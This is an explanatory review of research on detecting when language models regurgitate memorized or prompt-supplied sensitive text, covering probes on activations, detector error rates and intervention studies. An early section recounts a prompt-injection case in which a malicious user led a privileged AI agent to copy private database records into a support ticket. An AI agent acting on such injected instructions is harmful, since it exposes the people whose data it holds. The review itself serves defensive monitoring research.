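# Can a language model's internal signals reveal that it is reproducing sensitive or proprietary text?

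## What regurgitation is and how a detector is scored

Most of the text a large language model writes is new, at least in its wording, but some of it is copied. Regurgitation is when a model reproduces, word for word or nearly so, text from its training data or confidential material from its prompt. The copied text might be a copyrighted newspaper article or a customer's password, and its owner would usually want to stop it before anyone else reads it.

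An obvious way to detect regurgitation is to compare every output with a list of protected texts. A more ambitious way is to examine the model's internal signals as it writes, since these may differ between reciting a stored passage and composing a new one. If they differ reliably, a monitor could flag recitation without storing a copy of the protected text. Testing this first requires separating several ideas that discussions of leaks often confuse.

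### Weights and context

Leaked text can come from the model's weights or from its context. The weights are the billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use. The context is everything the model receives with a request, including the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which users do not normally see), the user's messages, documents that a search tool has fetched, and sometimes credentials that let the model operate other software.

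Training data and context both contain real secrets. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, cite a count of about 12,000 working passwords and API keys (passwords that programs use with one another) in a single archive of Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web that many developers train models on. They also describe a leak from context, in which a malicious user tricked an AI agent with privileged access to a database into copying private records into a support ticket, which in effect exposed the whole database.

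Mireshghallah and Li think privacy researchers focus on the wrong kind of leakage. They classified 1,322 privacy papers from 2016 to 2025 and found that 48.4 percent dealt with leakage of training data and only 2 percent with leakage through agents. They think the risk from the first, general phase of training is overrated, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times. They are more concerned about fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and often private collection that the model typically passes through several times.

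An operator can compare the output with a secret in the context because both belong to the same request. If the secret is stored in the weights instead, the operator may not know which of the many training documents the model is reproducing. The network may also use different processes to copy from a prompt and to recall from its weights, so a signal that detects one may not detect the other.

### Member, memorized, extractable

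A text is a member of the training data if the developer trained the model on it or on a near-duplicate. Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a given text is a member. A model has memorized a training text if it gives the text a higher probability than it would have given had it not been trained on that text. Extraction means getting the model to output a memorized text by prompting it.

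The probability in that definition has an exact meaning. Models handle text in tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. Given a prompt *p*, the probability of a passage *y* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

P(*y* | *p*) = P(*y*₁ | *p*) × P(*y*₂ | *p*, *y*₁) × … × P(*yₙ* | *p*, *y*₁, …, *yₙ*₋₁)

The product of the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens in a passage shrinks very fast as the passage gets longer, so researchers usually add up the logarithms of those probabilities, called log-probabilities.

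The "if it had never seen it" part is harder to measure. Strictly, it requires a second model trained on the same data except for the text in question. Training a new model for each text would take too much compute, so the usual shortcut, described in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), is to train a few models that each leave out a large batch of texts. A substitute that takes less compute is a matched control, which is a text similar to the one under test in source, style and length that the model never trained on and so cannot have memorized.

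Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, used such controls on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and their results show how widely the three ideas can differ. They paired books from the model's training data with newer books by the same authors, published too late for the model to have trained on them. The novel *Killer Instinct* was in the training data, but only one of its passages got a higher probability than the highest-scoring passage in its control, so the book is a member that the model has hardly memorized. *The Da Vinci Code* was also in the training data, and by the same test the model has memorized 68.5 percent of it.

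Even so, most of that 68.5 percent will never come out. Only 12.3 percent of the book is likely to appear verbatim within 100,000 attempts. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ can be far more probable than anything in the control and still need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) offer an analogy they admit is imperfect. Google Books permanently blocks some pages of its scanned books from view, but those pages are still in its database.

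Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoK* that a successful membership inference attack shows that the model memorized something about a record, but not what it memorized.

A definition of regurgitation has to specify how close a copy must be and how long. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it showed GPT-4 continuing one of its articles for hundreds of words with small slips, such as "key initiatives" where the newspaper had printed "priorities". Any sensible definition has to include such near-copies. One common method is to limit the number of edits needed to turn the output into the original; Cooper and colleagues allow five changed tokens in a stretch of fifty. Length matters because short matches happen by chance. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the field's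 standard minimum for claiming extraction as 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words. That minimum suits research on books but would miss a password, which is far shorter.

Cooper also warns that a model repeating text from its prompt is not evidence of memorization. A chatbot given the first line of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and told to repeat it will do so, but it would repeat a newly written sentence just as well. People who study extraction therefore screen out such copying as an error, but for someone protecting a system prompt, it is the leak they want to prevent.

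### Memorized and sensitive

Much of what models memorize is harmless. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) reports that the training text with the most influence on a 52-billion-parameter model's handling of the Gettysburg Address contains the speech almost word for word. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could recite the whole MIT license, a standard notice that programmers attach to free software. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) tested two versions of the later GPT-3 on the first hundred words of 42 open-source licenses. One version continued 23 of the licenses closely enough to count as memorized, and the other continued 30.

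The GPT-2 result comes from *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), which also sorts 604 memorized passages by kind. They include 109 news passages, 79 log files and error reports, 54 licenses and legal notices, and 25 religious texts. Contact details appear in 32 passages, 16 of them for private individuals and 16 for businesses. A flawless detector of memorized text would flag all 604 passages, including hundreds that nobody minds seeing.

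A detector of memorized text will also miss sensitive text that the model hasn't memorized. A customer's password may have appeared only once in the training data, too rarely for the model to have memorized it, or it may appear only in the current prompt.

The text itself also doesn't determine whether disclosing it is proper. Hartmann and colleagues note that an emergency service's phone number has the same form as a private one, yet it is useful for a model to have memorized it. In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) make the general case with a theory called contextual integrity, which holds that whether a disclosure is proper depends on whom the information concerns, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. In one of their examples, an employee shares his wife's social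 security number to set up insurance, though sharing it in almost any other message would be a serious breach.

Whether a text is confidential depends on its owner and the recipient, not on any property of the text or the model. Activations could at best show that a model is copying. A leak monitor would also need a separate source, such as a list or a policy, to specify which text the model must not copy and to whom.

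### What a detector can look at

The network turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. One part of the layer, attention, moves information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector, which is how a model can copy from its prompt. The rest of the layer works on each position separately. Activations are the numbers that the network computes at each layer. The model uses the last layer's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process with the longer text.

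A detector could read the output text, the token probabilities or the activations, but not everyone has access to all three. Anyone who receives the output can scan it, including a company whose staff use another company's chatbot. Whoever runs the model can always read the token probabilities, and some commercial services also return them to customers. Only whoever runs the model can read the activations, which means the provider of a closed model or anyone who has downloaded an open one.

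Reading activations in a live service has been awkward because most of the tools were for offline research. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that runs inside the serving software and can abort a request before the next token appears.

The model computes its token probabilities from the last layer's activations, so these activations hold at least as much information as the probabilities. But they are harder to get and interpret, so reading them is worthwhile only if it catches leaks that the log-probability misses.

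### How to train a probe

Researchers usually read a model's activations with a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of what the model is doing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind used probes to predict whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack.

They begin with example prompts that carry a label, 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless request. They run each prompt through the model and save the activation vector of every token at one layer near the middle. The simplest probe is linear. It has a weight vector **w** with as many entries as the activations, multiplies **w** with each token's activation vector **x** entry by entry, adds up the products, and averages the result over the *n* tokens of the prompt:

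score = (1/*n*) × (**w**·**x**₁ + **w**·**x**₂ + … + **w**·**x**ₙ) + *b*

A standard function converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts **w** and the constant *b* to bring these numbers as close as possible to the labels. The developers then use a second set of prompts to choose the threshold above which the probe raises an alarm, and a third set to measure the probe's errors. No prompt appears in more than one set.

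A probe takes very little extra compute to run, because the model computes the activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues' best probes did about as well as a full language model that read the same prompts, using less than a ten-thousandth of the compute, and Google now uses such probes on Gemini. But probes that the team trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and more generally a probe can fail when live traffic differs from its training examples.

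If the memorized examples are mostly software licenses and the harmless ones mostly chat, training may produce a weight vector that separates legal prose from chat. The probe will then score well without detecting memorization. Matched controls guard against this.

### Counting the errors

Take a detector that has checked 10,100 outputs, of which 100 were leaks:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
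|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless outputs | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of real cases that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 100 of 10,000, or 1 percent. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, here 80 of 180, or about 44 percent. The base rate is the share of traffic that contains leaks, here about 1 percent. More than half the alarms are therefore false despite the low false-positive rate, and precision falls as leaks get rarer.

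These figures all depend on the chosen threshold. Lowering it lets the detector catch more leaks but also makes it flag more harmless outputs. To avoid picking a threshold, many papers report the AUC, which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen leak above a randomly chosen harmless output. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.0.

A detector with a high AUC can still be useless. Suppose a detector gives its highest scores to famous quotations, which make up 10 percent of harmless outputs, and scores every leak below the quotations but above all other harmless outputs. A randomly chosen leak then scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless output nine times in ten, so the AUC is 0.9. But any threshold low enough to catch a leak also flags all the quotations, which gives a false-positive rate of at least 10 percent. If the operator can tolerate a rate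 of only 1 percent, the detector catches no leaks.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes a real case close to this one. It examines a simple attack that labels an image a member whenever an image classifier's error on it is low. On an even mix of members and non-members, the attack was right 60 percent of the time. Among the 1 percent of images with the lowest error, where membership should have been most likely, it was right only 48 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, it identified no members. It beat chance overall because the images with the highest error really were non-members.

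An average score can also hide a serious breach. Carlini and colleagues imagine an attack that is certain and correct about 0.1 percent of people and guesses about the rest. Its AUC is barely above 0.5, even though it completely breaches the privacy of those few people. They recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate, such as 0.1 percent or less. Measuring a rate that low requires many harmless test cases. With 500, a single false alarm is already a rate of 0.2 percent, so the sample is too small to distinguish a detector that errs once in a thousand harmless outputs from one that errs once in a million.

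## Classifiers trained on activations to spot memorized text

Researchers have trained probes to distinguish memorized text from other text in various small open models, and they often report accuracies above 95 percent. They chose the test texts themselves, and the measured accuracy depends heavily on which unmemorized texts they included for comparison.

Most of these experiments feed a finished text to the model and record its activations, instead of waiting for the model to write the text. This is a fair shortcut because a network computes the same activations for a passage whether a user pasted it in or the model produced it, as long as the preceding tokens are the same. A monitor would therefore have to ignore the prompt, or it would raise an alarm whenever a user pasted in a memorized text such as the Gettysburg Address.

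### A single neuron in Pythia 1B

*Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (Slonski, 2024) looked for memorization in Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion parameters. Slonski gathered famous speeches, Bible passages, licenses, nursery rhymes, song lyrics and similar texts, tested each on the model, and kept 100 that it predicted with very high confidence. Slonski then paired each with a control. For a famous speech, the control was a speech of similar style and length that the model had not memorized.

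Slonski labeled 10,000 tokens by hand, half of them memorized. No text contributed more than 100 tokens, so no single text, such as the US Constitution, could dominate the sample. Slonski also left out tokens that stop partway through a word, because a model that has just read "gira" will continue with "ffe" whether or not it has memorized the passage.

The next step was to find single activations that differ between the two groups. Slonski ranked them by Cohen's *d*, which compares the distance between two averages with the spread inside each group:

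*d* = (average on memorized tokens − average on other tokens) / pooled standard deviation

Many activations had a *d* above 1, which Slonski considers a useful separation. One of the clearest was neuron 6181 in layer 10. A neuron here is one of the numbers computed by the part of a layer that handles each position separately. The value of neuron 6181 tends to fall below about −1.3 on memorized tokens, and a cutoff on that value alone sorted 99 percent of the tokens correctly. Slonski picked the neuron from many thousands and doesn't describe testing it on a separate set of tokens, so its accuracy on new tokens is probably somewhat lower.

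Ten thousand tokens is a small training set for a probe, so Slonski used another neuron in the same layer, number 1857, to label more tokens from about 400 million tokens of SlimPajama, a public collection of text for training language models. Slonski labeled a token as memorized if it was in a run of at least ten tokens that were all on the memorized side of the neuron's threshold, and as not memorized if it was in a similar run on the other side. This gave a million tokens of each kind, and probes trained on them reached 99.9 percent accuracy.

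The 99.9 percent is weaker evidence than the 99 percent because nobody had checked whether those two million tokens were really memorized. Neuron 1857 had supplied the labels, so a probe could get a perfect score by agreeing with the neuron even where it was wrong. The rule about runs of ten also removed the borderline cases. The probes were not copying the neuron's value directly, since they were already very accurate at layer 3, seven layers before the neuron, but predicting that value is not the same as detecting memorization. Slonski also cautions that the memorized tokens came mostly from books, speeches, licenses and disclaimers, while the others came from anywhere, so a probe could have learned to tell those kinds of text apart.

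To deal with that last problem, Slonski tested the probe on a curated set in which the memorized and unmemorized samples were the same kinds of text, and accuracy stayed near 100 percent. This is the study's best result, but it is weakened because Slonski doesn't say whether these texts were new or had already been used to pick the neurons.

The study also doesn't compare the activations with log-probability. Slonski chose the memorized texts because the model predicted them with very high confidence, so a simple log-probability threshold might have separated them from their controls almost as well. Slonski correctly objects that common phrases and other predictable text also get high log-probabilities. But activations can also follow the model's general confidence. Activation 1668 in the residual stream has a correlation of about −0.7 with the probability of the model's top choice, and it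 is low on both memorized text and plain repetition. To avoid picking a neuron like this, Slonski sensibly tested the candidates on repeated text, factual recall and simple patterns, all labeled as not memorized. Without a log-probability score on the same tokens, however, we can't tell how much the activations added.

### Templates, disclaimers and misleading context

Cases where the activations and the log-probability disagree are the most informative. While labeling SlimPajama, Slonski set aside passages that neuron 1857 marked as memorized even though their average log-probability was below −2 (a probability of about 14 percent for a typical token). Slonski then read 1,000 of them.

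In 79.2 percent of cases, a few surprising tokens lowered the average log-probability of a passage that the model otherwise predicted well. Many were web templates that sites reuse with a new name or specification each time. Slonski reasonably counts these cases as correct detections. An average log-probability would miss them, though checking the individual tokens would find them. Another 10.6 percent were calls to action such as "Click here to...", and 7.4 percent were disclaimers. Slonski regards both as errors, caused by phrases so similar to each other that the model treats them like memorized text. The remaining 2.8 percent had no clear explanation.

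About a fifth of the sample was therefore wrong or unexplained. This is not a false-positive rate, because the sample includes only passages that the neuron flagged and the model predicted badly.

To fix this, Slonski trained new probes on labels that shrink toward zero as a token's log-probability falls. The average score on the mistaken tokens dropped from 0.91 to 0.27, while the average on properly memorized tokens fell only from 0.94 to 0.82. The fix worked by teaching the probe to predict log-probability, which anyone running the model can already read.

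The probe's score also depends on what comes before the text. Slonski measured it on the first 20 usable tokens of various speeches, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Speech | Text placed before it | Score at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Not memorized | Nothing | 0.0 |
| Not memorized | "Here is a passage from the Bible" | 2.2 |
| Not memorized | Five memorized speeches | 25.1 |
| Memorized | Nothing | 98.6 |
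| Memorized | Part of an unrelated book | 89.9 |
| Memorized | Five copies reworded with synonyms | 47.2 |
| Memorized | Five exact copies | 40.8 |

Five famous speeches in a row can make the next one look memorized too, even though the model's predictions for it hardly change. This false signal usually fades after the first 20 tokens. The drop in the last two rows would be a bigger problem for a leak monitor. If an assistant fetches a document that the model also memorized in training, the model can copy it from its context, and the memorization score falls by more than half even though the model reproduces the text word for word.

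Slonski covered that gap with a second probe, trained the same way to detect repetition, meaning text that copies something earlier in the context. It too came close to 100 percent accuracy. With five exact copies in front of the speech, it scored 100 at the last layer. It also detects loose copies, such as a blog post's title that reappears with hyphens in the post's web address. But harmless writing constantly repeats names and stock phrases, so the repetition probe alone could not distinguish a leaked system prompt from an ordinary reply that uses the customer's name twice.

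### Probes against the alternatives

*Preventing Memorized Completions Through White-Box Filtering* (Patel and Wang, 2024) compared probes with small text classifiers, which read only the words and are common in commercial moderation systems. The probes needed fewer training examples and fewer parameters, and did better in many tests on text unlike their training examples. This makes sense because the wording of a news article doesn't reveal whether a particular model has memorized it.

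Patel and Wang built a filter from their probe using rejection sampling. The model drafts a completion, and if the probe flags it, the system discards the draft and generates another. A false alarm uses extra computing time and changes the answer, which is much milder than a refusal, so the design could tolerate more false alarms than one that alerts a human. However, log-probability is a harder baseline for the probe to beat than a text classifier, because a text classifier has no access to the model.

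*MemLens* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did make that comparison, but for answers to math problems rather than passages of prose. Researchers call a benchmark problem contaminated if it was in a model's training data, because the model may then recall the answer without working it out. The contaminated problems in the study came from older collections, mainly the AIME, an American school competition, from 1983 to 2024, and included only those that the model answered exactly. The clean problems came from collections that appeared after the models did.

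One detector tracks how the model's answer forms across its layers. At each layer, it converts the current vector into token probabilities as though that layer were the last, a technique called the logit lens. It keeps only the probabilities of the digits 0 to 9, along with the largest of them and a measure of how evenly they are spread. These twelve numbers, plus the change in each since the previous layer, give 24 numbers per layer. A small neural network uses the whole sequence to classify the problem as contaminated (seen in training) or clean. One digit tends to become clearly more probable than the others within the first ten layers on contaminated problems, and later on clean ones.

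He and colleagues compared this detector with several output-side methods, including perplexity, which is the average log-probability on another scale. In each cell below, the first number is the true-positive rate and the second the false-positive rate, both in percent:

| Model | Detector, original wording | Perplexity, original wording | Detector, reworded | Perplexity, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
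| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6 / 5.6 | 87.6 / 1.1 | 63.1 / 2.2 | 29.2 / 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 89.4 / 5.6 | 96.1 / 3.8 | 56.2 / 2.6 | 38.4 / 3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7 / 12.8 | 93.7 / 11.2 | 63.0 / 4.1 | 36.1 / 10.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.5 / 14.8 | 70.0 / 39.7 | 93.1 / 13.1 | 63.7 / 42.3 |

The activations help most with reworded problems, where perplexity misses the majority of cases in three of the four models. On the original wording, the detector clearly beats perplexity only on Qwen3-8B. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B it catches fewer cases and raises more false alarms, and on the other two models it catches somewhat more cases but also raises more false alarms. The results on the original wording are the ones that matter for a leak monitor, since regurgitated text stays close to the original. The detector's false-positive rates of 5.6 to 14.8 percent are at least 50 times the 0.1 percent that Carlini and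 colleagues recommend as a benchmark.

The detector might also be responding to a style of problem, because the contaminated problems are older than the clean ones and come mostly from different collections. He and colleagues partly addressed this by fine-tuning a model on some of the clean problems for 32 passes, so that the problems stayed the same but the model had now trained on them. In the largest version of the experiment, the share that the detector flagged rose from 2.2 percent to 45.1 percent, so training does produce the signal. But the detector still classified more than half of the problems as clean, even though the model was by then answering 78.5 percent of them exactly, up from 17.8 percent.

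He and colleagues also ran the detector on the math questions in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, and it flagged 94.9 percent of them for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model's accuracy was 33 points higher on the flagged questions. Nearly all of MMLU's math questions may have leaked into the training data, but the model might also settle on a digit early when a question is easy, which would produce the same pattern. Nobody outside the developer knows which questions were in the training data, so the 94.9 percent figure is not evidence for or against the detector.

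### A probe tested on a text it was not trained on

Even when the controls match the memorized texts perfectly in style, using only a few texts is a problem. A probe trained on the MIT license and one control can separate them perfectly by detecting a few words, without learning anything about memorization. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) addresses this problem by training a probe on several such pairs and testing it on a new pair. If the probe still succeeds, the memorized texts must share something in the activations beyond their particular words.

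The researchers began with texts that most models have memorized: four software licenses, a Creative Commons notice, two stock lines of Python code and "lorem ipsum" filler. They used only texts with a high enough average log-probability per token. For each text, they wrote a control in the same register that the model does not reproduce. The MIT license begins "Permission is hereby granted", and its control begins "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions". They then wrote a second control for each text, which for the MIT license begins "Authorization is hereby withheld, universally and permanently".

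To get more than one example from each text, they put each of 24 neutral openings in front of it and recorded the activations at the final token for every layer. For each layer, they trained a linear probe on all the pairs but one and tested it on the 24 memorized and 24 control versions of the remaining pair. They repeated this until every pair had been tested, then averaged the results to get the probe's accuracy at that layer.

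That accuracy is still too flattering, since any two differently worded sets of texts may be separable to some degree. Rupa and Andy measured how much by training the same kind of probe to tell the first set of controls from the second. The model had memorized neither set, so a probe that responded only to memorization would have scored 0.5. In the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium, it scored about 0.7, and in those of Mistral-7B about 0.8. Only in Pythia-70M did it stay near 0.5. A study without this step would have counted all of that as memorization. Rupa and Andy subtract it:

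gap = accuracy(memorized vs. first control) − accuracy(first control vs. second control)

In the last layer of Pythia-70M, for example, the two accuracies are 0.992 and 0.455, a gap of +0.537. Averaged over all layers, the gap is +0.35 for Pythia-70M with eight pairs of texts, +0.19 for GPT-2 Medium with seven and +0.30 for Mistral-7B with five. In four Pythia models of 70 million to a billion parameters, all tested on the same seven pairs, it ranges from +0.27 to +0.33, with no clear trend with size.

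Rupa and Andy ran the same test on an untrained Pythia-70M with random weights. Its average gap was +0.19, compared with +0.32 for the trained model on the same seven pairs. An untrained network has memorized nothing, so its gap must come from the wording of the texts, and wording could account for nearly three fifths of the trained model's average gap. Rupa and Andy reply that the two gaps appear in different layers. The untrained network's gap is largest in the first layer, at +0.33, and has vanished by the last. The trained model's gap peaks at +0.64 in the fourth of its six layers and is still +0.24 in the last. That is a fair reply, and it means the real evidence of memorization in this study comes from the deeper layers.

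Wording may matter there too. Both controls for the MIT license turn a permission into a refusal. If many of the other controls have a similar twist, the subtraction doesn't remove its effect, because both sets of controls share it. A stricter test supports this suspicion. Rupa and Andy built 12 memorized and control continuations that share the same opening and use a matched mix of tokens. Accuracy on these fell to between 0.59 and 0.73, from 0.99 in the main experiment, so some signal beyond vocabulary remains, but it is much weaker.

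They also tried a larger collection from the Pile, the public dataset on which the Pythia models trained, so the documents were certain to have been in the training data. From 4,000 documents, they took the 30 that Pythia-70M predicted best and compared them with documents it predicted worst. The gap peaked at +0.41, and the probe's accuracy there was 0.965. But the model's top guess was right for 98 percent of tokens in the first group and 35 percent in the second, so anyone with access to the output could separate the groups without a probe. And because the model trained on both groups, the comparison is between text it predicts well and text it predicts badly, which overlaps with memorization but is not the same.

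Text can be easy to predict for reasons other than memorization. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) trained classifiers on a model's attention weights, the numbers that set how much each token draws on each earlier one. They found that the usual categories of memorization match these weights poorly, and proposed distinguishing between text that a model recalls because its training data contained many copies and text that it reproduces by guessing well. A classifier that doesn't separate the two will flag much text that the model would have written even without memorizing it.

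Rupa and Andy tested a probe from a late layer of GPT-2 Medium on 19 legal passages that the model had not memorized. The probe called 14.9 percent of them memorized. A probe on the model's input vectors, before the first layer, called 93.9 percent memorized, evidently because it had learned to recognize legal prose. Even at the lower rate, a company whose staff draft contracts would get a false alarm on about one harmless passage in seven.

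### Removing the signal

If the direction that the probe uses were also what makes the model recite, removing it should stop the recitation. Rupa and Andy tested this in Pythia-70M. At layer four, where the gap was largest, they took each activation vector **h** and subtracted the part that lies along the probe's weight vector **w**, scaled to length 1:

**h**′ = **h** − (**h**·**w**)**w**

The gap at that layer fell from +0.64 to +0.16, but the model kept reciting the memorized texts. Their log-probability fell by at most 0.116 per token, a relative drop of about 11 percent in a typical token's probability. So the signal accompanies recall but does not drive it, at least at that layer.

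Slonski had found a seemingly opposite result. Subtracting activations along the directions of the Pythia 1B probes stopped the model from reproducing its memorized texts, while its predictions for other text barely changed. For the line from Martin Luther King's speech about children who will "one day live in a nation", the altered model ranked "house" first at 22 percent, followed by "place" at 11 percent. But Slonski intervened across the network and used an automated search to find the strengths that best suppressed memorized text, whereas Rupa and Andy changed a single layer, and later layers partly rebuilt the signal. The two findings are compatible because a direction at one layer can be a by-product of recall even though a coordinated change at many layers disrupts whatever produces recall.

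For a monitor, it matters more whether the signal disappears when the model stops reciting the text. Rupa and Andy tested this in a tiny transformer that they had trained to recall nine secrets. They applied MEMIT, a published method for editing the weights that store an association, and the probability of the memorized continuations dropped from 0.98 to less than 0.0001. The probe still identified the memorized openings with an accuracy of 1.000. They present this as a weakness of unlearning methods, which is reasonable because a trace of the secret may survive in the network. In a leak monitor, it would cause false alarms, because the probe would fire on text that the model can no longer leak.

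### Private strings

A model may process licenses, famous speeches and competition problems in a distinctive way because they have many copies on the web, whereas passwords and medical records rarely do. It is hard to tell from activations even whether a text was in the training data, except on favorable benchmarks. Linear probes in *From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reached an AUC of 0.78 on one collection but only 0.55 and 0.61 on two others.

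Rupa and Andy ran a small test of whether a probe can detect memorized private strings. They fine-tuned Pythia-70M on a made-up secret until the model predicted it almost perfectly, then applied the probe that had learned from licenses and boilerplate. The probe scored 0.52 at one layer and 0.5 at all the others, which is about chance. They next planted five secrets at once and trained a new probe on four at a time to find the fifth, but its accuracy was only 0.51. Fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the single secret to nearly zero, the maximum, so a measure based on the model's outputs would at least have shown that the model assigned unusually high probability to an arbitrary string.

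The model was very small and the fine-tuning was brief, so larger models may behave differently. But the result is evidence against the idea that a single probe trained on well-known texts can recognize memorized secrets in general. The probe also failed on text from the fine-tuning data, which Mireshghallah and Li consider riskier than general training data.

A probe trained on private-looking records can do better, as Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, found with a probe that works while the model writes. To train it, they compare the model with a second one that has had less exposure to the protected texts. For each token, they take the difference in log-probability:

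difference = log P(token | model) − log P(token | less exposed model)

In "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models give the word "is" a high probability, so the difference between their predictions there is near zero. Only the model trained on the record gives the digits a high probability, so the difference there is large. In one test, this difference alone predicted which tokens a third model had learned from exposure with an AUC of 0.95, while the first model's confidence scored 0.48, no better than guessing.

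The second model would be expensive to run all the time, so Zhang and colleagues use it only in advance, to find a direction in the activations that goes with large differences. While the model writes, a probe measures each activation vector along that direction. Above a threshold, a correction pushes the vector away from the memorized continuation. They tried this on Qwen2.5-7B, which they had fine-tuned on synthetic personal records, with either three or eight copies of each. A stricter version of the gate acts only when two tokens in a row pass the threshold. The last column gives their score for the usefulness of the model's other output, where higher is better:

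| Copies of each record | Gate | Records reproduced in full | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 77% | 0.610 |
| 3 | One token | 1% | 0.220 |
| 3 | Two in a row | 35% | 0.467 |
| 8 | None | 100% | 0.600 |
| 8 | One token | 84% | 0.473 |
| 8 | Two in a row | 100% | 0.570 |

With three copies, the simple gate stops almost all of the leaks but reduces the model's usefulness by nearly two thirds. The stricter gate reduces usefulness less but stops only about half of the leaks. With eight copies, when the model has memorized every record, the simple gate stops only 16 percent of leaks and the stricter one stops none. These figures do not show whether the probe missed the records or the correction was too weak to change the output.

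Zhang and colleagues did not set up the probe to raise alarms. They put the threshold at the level that a tenth of the tokens in their calibration text exceed, so if ordinary traffic resembled that text, a 500-token answer would trip the gate about 50 times. They caution that a high reading marks only a candidate position and does not prove memorization. A small unneeded correction may do little harm to an answer, but an operator could not investigate 50 alerts for every reply. A leak alarm would need a far higher threshold. Experiments with probes so far have used models of at most about eight billion parameters and texts that researchers selected. They do not show how many real leaks would still exceed that higher threshold in live traffic.

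## What interventions show about how models recall text

A probe trained on software licenses can recognize a leaked medical record only if the model processes the two in a similar way. A probe's accuracy can't show this, because the probe may be reading a by-product of recall, as Rupa and Andy's apparently did. A more direct test is to change something inside the model and see whether it still recites memorized text. If one change stops the model from reciting any kind of memorized text but doesn't affect its other writing, then recall is a distinct process that a monitor might detect.

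The experiments so far suggest that recall is only partly distinct from other writing. Some parts of a network matter more for reciting, but there are many of them and they also serve other tasks. Models also produce much of a recited passage by ordinary prediction.

### Ablation, patching and gradients

The simplest intervention is ablation, which means disabling a component, often an attention head. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head has its own weights and processes information from earlier tokens independently. Researchers set a head's output to zero, or to the average of the other heads' outputs, and check whether the model still recites the text. However, any sufficiently serious damage stops recitation. For example, a model that can no longer write English can't recite the Gettysburg Address. Researchers therefore also have to measure how well the altered model handles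 other text.

Patching is more precise. Researchers run the model on two prompts, save an activation vector from one run, and paste it into the same place in the other. Suppose the model continues the first prompt with a memorized passage and the second with new text. If pasting a single vector from the second run into the first stops the model from reproducing the passage, the vector it replaced carried something that was needed for recall. Repeating this for every layer and token shows where recall depends on the prompt.

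Large models have too many components to test one by one, so researchers often start with gradients. The loss is the average negative log-probability of a text, and its gradient shows how much a slight change to each weight would change the loss. One backward pass computes this for all the weights. But a gradient only predicts the effect of a small change, so careful researchers follow it with an actual intervention.

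### A head that attends to rare words

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) traced gradients in GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They gave it the first 50 tokens of 13,450 passages from the Pile, its training data. It reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 442 of them. They compared these with 12,422 passages on which it got at most 10 tokens right before its first mistake.

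On the memorized passages, the gradients were concentrated more in the lower layers, and head 2 in layer 1 stood out. This head attends mainly to the rarest tokens in the prompt, with a correlation of −0.97 between its attention to a token and how common that token is. Rare tokens also mattered for recall. In one passage, replacing the word "email" with a random token stopped the model from reproducing 45 of the 50 memorized tokens, even though "email" came about 20 tokens before the continuation. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a passage's rare words as a signature for looking it up.

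They then retrained only the 0.1 percent of weights with the largest gradients. This made the model forget more of the memorized passages, and did less harm to its other continuations, than retraining all the weights. Retraining a random 0.1 percent did not work. This is good evidence that the selected weights matter for these passages, but weaker evidence that one head is responsible for recall. Patching pointed to other components, and the team concluded that memorization is spread across many layers. They nevertheless proposed training a classifier on activations to detect recitation as it begins.

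Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for that beginning in the same model. A circuit is the smallest set of connections between components that still produces a behavior when researchers corrupt all the other connections. To find the token where recall starts or fails, Lasy and colleagues took 4,047 perfectly memorized Wikipedia passages and shortened each prompt until the model no longer followed the original. After an opening like "Kim Woon-sung is a South Korean fencer", the memorized text continues with a period, but the model predicts "who".

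Researchers found circuits for starting recall and for continuing it, with at most 5 percent of the model's connections. The circuits for starting recall could also continue it, but those for continuing it could not start it. Circuits for blocking recall also worked on code, emails and web pages, while those for causing it were more specific to one kind of text.

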